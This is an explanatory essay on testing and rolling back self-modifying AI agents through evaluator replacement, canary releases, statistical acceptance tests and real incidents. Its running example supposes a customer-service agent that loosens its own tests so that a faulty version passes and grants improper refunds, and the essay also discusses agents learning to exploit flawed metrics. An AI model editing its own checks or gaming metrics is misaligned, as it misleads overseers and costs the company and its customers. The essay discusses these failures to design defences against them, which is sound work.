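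Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, describe a system in which agents and evaluators improve together. It searches through many versions of both, following three rules:

1. The evaluator stays frozen within each period, so that every agent in that period faces the same standard.
2. At the end of a period, new evaluators compete with the current one on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded. A new evaluator has to do better than the current one to replace it.
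3. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and any scores from other sources.

The comparison in the second rule allows for small samples. If an evaluator has been right *S* times and wrong *F* times, its rating is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), which represents the plausible values of its true accuracy. At the fifth percentile, an evaluator that was right on 9 of 10 examples has a rating of about 0.64, and one that was right on 80 of 100 has a rating of about 0.73. The second rates higher despite its lower raw accuracy because there is more evidence for it.

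The system can still replace an evaluator with a worse one. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within *η* of the truth, and the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, the new evaluator is at most 2*η* worse than the old one. If estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, one replacement could make the evaluator up to 6 points worse.

Erasing the retired evaluator's scores had a large effect on which agents the search preferred. After a replacement, the new ranking of agents had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the old ranking when the old scores remained, but the correlation settled well below 1 when they were erased. Keeping the old scores would have let the retired evaluator continue to influence the choice of agents.

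On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent from this method solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. Each figure comes from a single search, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The experiment on scientific papers gives a clearer reason to change evaluators, because a permanently frozen reviewer would have kept its bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the comparison search accepted these papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and found one that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates.

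The method still depends on known answers and scoring code that the agents cannot change. For the customer-service agent, the known answers could be past complaints in which people had decided whether a refund was due. The company would have to update them whenever its refund policy changed.

### Reverting an evaluator

The erasure rule also applies when an operator restores an old evaluator. Suppose version 5 of the agent scored 80% on the original tests and version 9 scored 90% on the loosened ones. These scores aren't comparable, so after restoring the original tests, the operator has to erase the 90% score and retest version 9 before deciding which version to restore.

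The operator should stop using such scores but keep them in an archive. Iacob and colleagues' system discards them, which is reasonable for a search that only moves forward, but someone who later reverts an evaluator will want its earlier results back. If the operator also saves the agents' outputs, the restored evaluator can score them without running every agent again.

The loosened tests may also have approved other edits during the five days. Restoring the tests does not remove those edits, so the operator has to retest each one or return to a version from before the tests changed.

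Restoring the agent and its tests from one checkpoint undoes the agent's changes to the tests, but it can also delete tests the operator has added since. Suppose the operator discovers the refund fault and writes a test that detects it. A full restore to last week's checkpoint would delete that test and bring back a set that may have missed the fault. The operator should therefore store evaluators separately from the agent, and can then confirm the recovery by running the original tests together with the new one.

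### Scoring old and new versions against each other

When the agent and the evaluator have both changed, a higher score could come from either change. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend scoring saved versions of the agent with different versions of the evaluator under identical conditions. Comparing the scores that different evaluators give the same agent then measures the change in the evaluator, while comparing different agents' scores under the same evaluator measures the change in the agent.

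For the refund example, the pass rates might look like this:

| | Original tests | Loosened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 96% | 98% |
| Faulty agent | 71% | 97% |

The company's records contain only two of these figures, 96% before the change and 97% after it, which suggest an improvement of one point. The other two show that the agent became 25 points worse under the original tests, and that loosening the tests then raised the faulty agent's score by 26 points.

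The same edit to the tests raised the old agent's score by only 2 points. Loosening the tests in general would probably have helped both agents by similar amounts, so the difference suggests that the edit loosened tests that the new agent in particular was failing. But a legitimate new test for a feature that only the new agent has would also favour the new agent, so someone has to read the tests to tell which happened.

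Both agents must stay frozen during the comparison, since an agent that learns from the test conversations will change between measurements. The operator should also repeat each run, because results vary by chance. Scoring saved answers removes variation in the agent's behaviour but not any variation in a judge model's scores.

Both sets of tests may be wrong. The original tests could have missed the fault, in which case all four figures would be too high. Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed reference loses coverage as new kinds of failure appear, and they advise operators to keep old references alongside new ones and score some of the same saved versions with both. They also warn that a different prompt alone does not make a second judge model independent, since models with shared training data may have the same blind spots.

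Keeping the rejected edits also makes it possible to check whether the evaluator tends to choose harmful edits. Gong and colleagues compare the average risk of the accepted edits with that of all the edits the agent proposed. If two proposed edits lead to harmful actions in 10% and 30% of cases, their average risk is 20%. An evaluator that always picks the second raises the risk by 10 percentage points through selection alone.

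All of this requires a working copy of the old evaluator. A test suite is easy to save, but a judge model hosted by another company may become unavailable when that company retires it. The operator can reduce this risk by using a judge with downloadable weights, or by keeping a set of human-labelled examples.

Gong and colleagues also say that changes to an evaluator must be approved by an authority that the proposed change cannot modify or replace. The customer-service agent could still suggest new refund tests, but they would not take effect until someone outside its control approved them.

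## Releasing a change to a few users first

Even an accurate evaluator limits the harm only if it detects a fault while few people have the new version. The sixth premise of the case for rollback is that detection happens this early. Operators use canary releases, which give a change to a few users first, to make that premise true. A canary release works well when a fault is large, common and immediate. But a self-modifying agent's faults may be small, rare or slow to appear, and the agent may change during the trial.

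### How a canary release works

The operator first chooses who gets the new version. The group has to be large enough, and the trial long enough, to cover a representative sample of requests, including those at busy times, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Google strongly advises running only one of these trials, called canaries, at a time because overlapping trials can contaminate each other's results. The length of a trial therefore depends on how often the team releases, and a team that releases every day cannot test each version for a week.

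Google recommends measuring the few metrics that best reflect problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. For a web service, these might be failed requests and slow responses. Each metric needs a limit on how far the two groups may differ. Bad releases get through if the limit is too loose, but a strict limit stops good releases, and engineers who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the canary.

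The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. Google considers it risky to replace the old version for everyone and compare results from before and after the release, because so much else changes over time. After a Monday release, for example, an operator would be comparing a working day with a weekend. The measurement period also has to match the length of the trial. If an operator judges a 30-minute canary by errors over the past hour, errors from before the trial can make a good release fail.

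The release software can reverse a failed canary automatically. A version that passes goes to a larger group. The first stage tests for crashes and outright failures, and later stages have enough traffic for subtler measurements.

Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. That is a large benefit for fairly little effort, but most incidents still need another defence.

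### How many conversations a trial needs

In the refund example, the faulty version went to all customers at once. A 1% canary would have given it 100 of the 10,000 daily conversations. To tell a rate *p*₁ from a rate *p*₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 applies to a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference 80% of the time. If the fault raises the share of conversations that end in a refund from 3% to 13%, *n* is about 112. The company would probably have caught the fault in just over a day, after about 11 improper refunds instead of 5,000.

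This assumes the company was counting refunds. Customers who received money they were not owed gave high ratings, so a trial scored on ratings would have favoured the faulty version.

Smaller faults take much longer to detect. The table assumes that the old version fails in 2% of conversations.

| Failure rate of the new version | Conversations needed in each group | Time at a 1% share | Time at a 10% share |
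|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| 5% | 590 | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 3% | 3,800 | 38 days | 4 days |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 138 days | 14 days |

Comparing the canary with all the remaining traffic, instead of a control group of equal size, would roughly halve the 138 days. Even then, few companies would wait two months to find the fault in the last row, which would cause 50 extra failures a day after a full release. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the first stage as too small for subtle metrics but large enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes.

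A smaller share does not always reduce the total harm. At either share in the table, the new version has to handle about 13,800 conversations before the company can detect the half-point difference, and about 69 of them will fail because of the fault. Cutting the share to a tenth makes the trial ten times as long. A smaller share does reduce the total harm when the delay does not depend on sample size, as in the refund example, where nobody looked at the refund total for five days.

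These figures also treat every conversation as independent, but one customer may have several. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial in which users averaged 1.26 to 1.53 conversations, depending on the task. Correcting for repeat conversations weakened one result as much as removing a third of the trial's conversations would have. With a similar correction, the 13,800 in the table would become about 20,700.

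LinkedIn's trial was quick because half of the users got the new system and the improvement was large. The new system resolved 42.7% of product and technical questions without human help, compared with 33.7% for the old one. The company had planned to run the trial for four weeks but stopped after two, using a statistical correction for looking at the results early.

### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

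If the new version does serious harm once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 30,000 conversations, which would take 300 days if the new version handled 1% of them each day. After a full release, the harm would happen about once a day.

A trial that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety. If no harm appears in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a full release handling 10,000 conversations a day would produce 30 cases of harm daily.

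Limiting what the agent may do is more useful here than running a longer trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests restricting which tools a canary can use, how many calls it can make and how much it can spend. For an agent that can modify records, it suggests either running the new version without letting it act or requiring a person to approve its actions. It also recommends handling rare catastrophes separately from average scores, which they would barely change. For instance, a $100 cap on each refund prevents a $5,000 refund even if the trial gave no sign that the agent might grant one.

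### An agent that changes during its own trial

A conventional program does not change during a canary release. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) considers agents that complete one live task, receive feedback on it and may then update their stored context, harness or weights before the next. Such an agent could run as a different version in each of 1,000 conversations.

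If an agent edits itself during the trial, its average result may not describe any single version of it. For example, if it fails in 2% of its first 900 conversations, makes a bad edit and then fails in 12% of the last 100, its average failure rate is 3%. That might be within the limit, but the company would then release the version that fails 12% of the time to everyone.

The two groups may also influence each other. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the canary and their second goes to the control. The canary's answer can change what the user asks next, and so change the control's behaviour. Shared memory makes this much more likely for an agent. If the canary saves a note that refunds produce good ratings, agents in the control group may read it and grant more refunds too. Suppose the canary's refund rate is 13% and the control's has risen from 3% to 10%. The trial would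 then measure a difference of 3 points instead of 10 while the fault was spreading to the other 99% of customers.

Google recommends checking absolute limits as well as the difference between the groups. In this case, an alarm set at a 5% refund rate would go off for both groups.

Some effects take longer to appear than any ordinary canary lasts. Small trials of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had gone well, and users' attachment to a friendly model can take weeks to build. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that the change in the data that prompted a new version of a model may also corrupt that version, and that the trial runs while the data are still shifting. A control group shows which version does better during the trial, but that version may not be the better one a month later.

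### Repeated trials and false acceptances

An agent that edits itself every day runs hundreds of trials a year, and some useless edits will pass by luck. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) measured how often this happens under the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a small test set. ZayxShawn scored edits to the system prompts of small Qwen2.5 models on the same 40 problems, then checked the accepted edits on 120 fresh problems.

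When no real improvement was available and the models' answers varied from run to run, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits in each run. Between 72% and 100% of these edits brought no gain on the fresh problems. The smallest model finished 4.9 percentage points less accurate than it started.

PACE replaces the rule with a test modelled on betting. The current and proposed versions answer the same problems, and the test ignores any problem that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when only the proposed version is right, and shrinks by half when only the current one is. If the proposed version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE accepts the edit only if the stake reaches 20. Eight increases in a row from the start are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

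The bound holds however often the operator checks the stake, so they can stop the test as soon as the evidence is clear. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if the operator keeps checking it and stops at a favourable moment.

When no improvement was available, PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the noise, PACE accepted only that edit in all five runs, while 30% to 42% of the edits that the simple rule accepted were false gains. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well in that case. PACE is worse at catching small gains. When an edit worth about 18 percentage points was available, PACE captured an average of 14 of those points.

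The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so an agent that proposed a useless edit every day could still get about 18 of them accepted in a year. The experiments covered only prompt edits on arithmetic and science questions, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. PACE cannot run unaltered on live conversations, because it must test both versions on the same problem and each customer talks to only one version. It is better suited to testing edits before the canary begins.

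PACE keeps the old version unless the new one proves better, whereas a canary usually promotes the new version unless it looks worse. The canary's default makes sense when engineers have a good reason for each release, but it is riskier when an agent produces edits every day. With 100 conversations in each group, a rise in failures from 2% to 2.5% would trigger an alarm only about 4% of the time. Twenty edits that each added half a percentage point would bring the failure rate to 12%, and each one would probably pass.

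An agent can also use the trials to learn which edits pass. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes strategies for a recommendation service, tests them on live users and uses the results to write the next ones. People screen its proposals for risks to the system but do not judge their benefits. Learning from the results should improve the agent's proposals if the metric is sound, but if the metric is flawed, the agent will get better at exploiting the flaw.

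### Why more traffic doesn't correct a biased metric

A larger trial reduces the effect of chance but not of bias. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* shows this with 3,000 simulated campaigns for each combination of bias and sample size. Each campaign contained ten proposed changes, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good change raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The operator required evidence of a gain of at least 0.05 to accept a change.

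In one condition the evaluator overrated every change by 0.25, so a harmful change appeared to gain 0.15. A rule that relied on this evaluator accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, whether it used 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 observations per change. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful change by chance, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1 in 1,024, so the rule accepted a harmful change in practically every campaign that contained one.

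When the evaluator overrated changes by only 0.10, harmful changes appeared to have no effect, and the rule accepted none of them. An operator can therefore use a biased metric if the bias is small compared with the margin they require, but they have to know how large the bias is.

The paper's remedy is to have both the evaluator and a trusted reference score a separate sample, estimate the evaluator's bias from it, and subtract that estimate with an allowance for error. This version of the rule accepted no harmful changes in any of the main simulations. It accepted only 53% to 76% of good changes with 5,000 observations, but all of them with 20,000. When the separate sample was unrepresentative, with a bias of 0.05 compared with 0.25 in the real test, the rule accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 campaigns.

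It also requires a lot of data. The paper's deliberately cautious formula calls for about 84,600 observations per metric to reliably detect a margin of 0.10 for the first change, and 232,000 for the hundredth. Even the first change would need more than eight days of the company's entire traffic, and four fifths of its observations need a verdict from the trusted reference. If the reference is a person who takes two minutes per verdict, those verdicts would take about 2,250 hours.

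The simulations contain no agent, but they match the refund example well. Customer ratings are too high for any version that gives money away, so a trial on half of the traffic would only make the company more confident in the faulty version. Having staff check a random sample of refunds from each group would be a cheaper precaution than the full correction.

### An update that CrowdStrike withdrew after 78 minutes

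CrowdStrike makes software that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty configuration file to Windows machines, which began to crash. It released the file at 04:09 UTC and reverted it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices.

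The rollback protected machines that had not yet received the file. Many that had received it kept crashing before they could download the good version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart the crashing machines and, if that failed, to repair them by hand, which could require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Five days later, more than 97% of the usual number of machines were online, and this rose to about 99% on 29 July.

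Rolling back an agent has the same weakness if the faulty agent must help carry out the rollback. For instance, if the agent loads its own updates, a bad edit to its update code could prevent it from receiving the correction.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch. The new file required the software to check a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but tests and several earlier files had not revealed it because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. Releasing those earlier files to a few users first would not have revealed it either.

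A canary release of CrowdStrike's July file would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, starting with its own staff, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did not do this for the faulty file, which it classed as configuration data. It has since added stages for such files, with a waiting period after each one. An operator of a self-modifying agent could easily make the same distinction, staging new models and code while letting memory notes take effect everywhere at once. Staging would then have missed the first bad edit in the refund example, which was a memory note.

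### Faults that a staged release can miss

A staged release tests only the parts of a system that run during it. Willison (2025) quotes Google Cloud's report on an outage caused by code that the company had released region by region. The part that failed needed a policy change to trigger it, so it never ran during the rollout and the fault went undetected.

Other faults do appear, but only intermittently. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)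 reports that the routing bug affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The average also did not show how unevenly the routing bug affected people. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server, and their later requests were likely to go there too. A trial that compares only average scores can miss a fault like this, so the operator should also compare the worst-affected users in each group. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found the causes and put fixes in place.

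Anthropic reported a similar failure in April 2026. Its report covered three changes, including the line limiting the length of Claude Code's answers. Another change, released on 26 March, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once if a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself.

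The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a canary with mostly short sessions would have been unlikely to reveal it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, which supports Google's advice to run one trial at a time. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic says it will now use gradual rollouts and soak periods, which are waits before a release reaches more users, for any change that might make the model less capable.

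Users can sometimes see problems that a company's metrics miss. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. A company could track such habits directly during a canary release, for example by counting how many files the agent reads before it changes one. That might reveal a decline before it shows up in the agent's success rate.

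### Freezing and isolating the version under test

The simplest remedy for an agent that changes during its trial is to freeze it until the trial ends. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires this and treats any later edit as a new candidate that needs its own test. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) also freezes both the old and the edited version, and reruns them on the evaluation tasks rather than judging the old version by the failures that prompted the edit.

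Freezing the agent makes clear which version the operator has tested, but gives little evidence of what that version will do once it can edit itself again. In the refund example, the first memory note might barely have affected the agent's behaviour initially, so a frozen trial could have passed it. The later notes and the rewritten prompt would have followed after the release. To test the editing process, an operator has to let it run in a small, separate group. The LinkedIn trial partly did this, because the new system included its own improvement loop. Its results are therefore evidence for the whole system and do not show how much any single prompt contributed.

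The separate group needs its own memory, logs and customers. Wang and colleagues assigned each user to one group for the whole trial, so nobody dealt with both systems. Their agent also keeps no hidden memory between sessions, and any lasting knowledge has to pass through a versioned and tested release. An isolated agent that learns from only 1% of the traffic learns slowly. Isolation is also never complete, because customers who discover that complaints produce refunds may tell others, including people in the control group.

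After a failed trial, the operator has to keep the trial's records away from the next version. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) automatically restores the parent version and quarantines the records that triggered the rollback, but lets other usable records from the same batch inform the next edit. Quarantining everything the failed version produced would be safer, because shared data can carry a fault even when no single record looks bad.

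### Long-lived holdouts and slower change

A holdout is a group that stays on an old version for months while everyone else gets the updates. It can reveal a decline that every short trial has missed. If twenty edits have raised the failure rate from 2% to 12%, the company needs only about 100 conversations in each group to see the difference. A 5% holdout reaches that number in about five hours. Keeping the holdout for months also gives slow effects time to appear.

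The holdout's customers go without real improvements, and their version becomes outdated as products and policies change, so the company eventually has to replace it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows a replacement only after a fresh comparison between the old reference version and the new one, with a fixed limit on how much worse the new one may be. The allowed losses add up across replacements. If each of five replacements may lose 2 points and the live version may be 3 points below the latest reference, the agent could end up 13 points below the original while passing every test.

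The operator can also limit how often the agent changes. With a 5% share, a trial that can detect a half-point rise in failures takes about 28 days, so only 13 fit in a year. An agent that edits itself daily would have to save its edits and release them together. Combining edits makes a steady decline easier to notice, because seven edits that each add half a point would raise the failure rate from 2% to 5.5%, which a 5% canary could detect in about a day. But a good edit can hide a bad one in the same release, and if the trial fails, someone has to work out which edit was responsible.

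LinkedIn's improvement loop typically runs once a week, which suits a service with tens of thousands of conversations to compare. A smaller service would need to wait longer or accept that it will miss small faults. The wait can also vary between changes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes sorting changes by risk before testing them, with longer trials and stricter approval for those that affect money or sensitive data. The customer-service company could release a wording change after a short trial and hold any change to the refund rules for the full 28 days.
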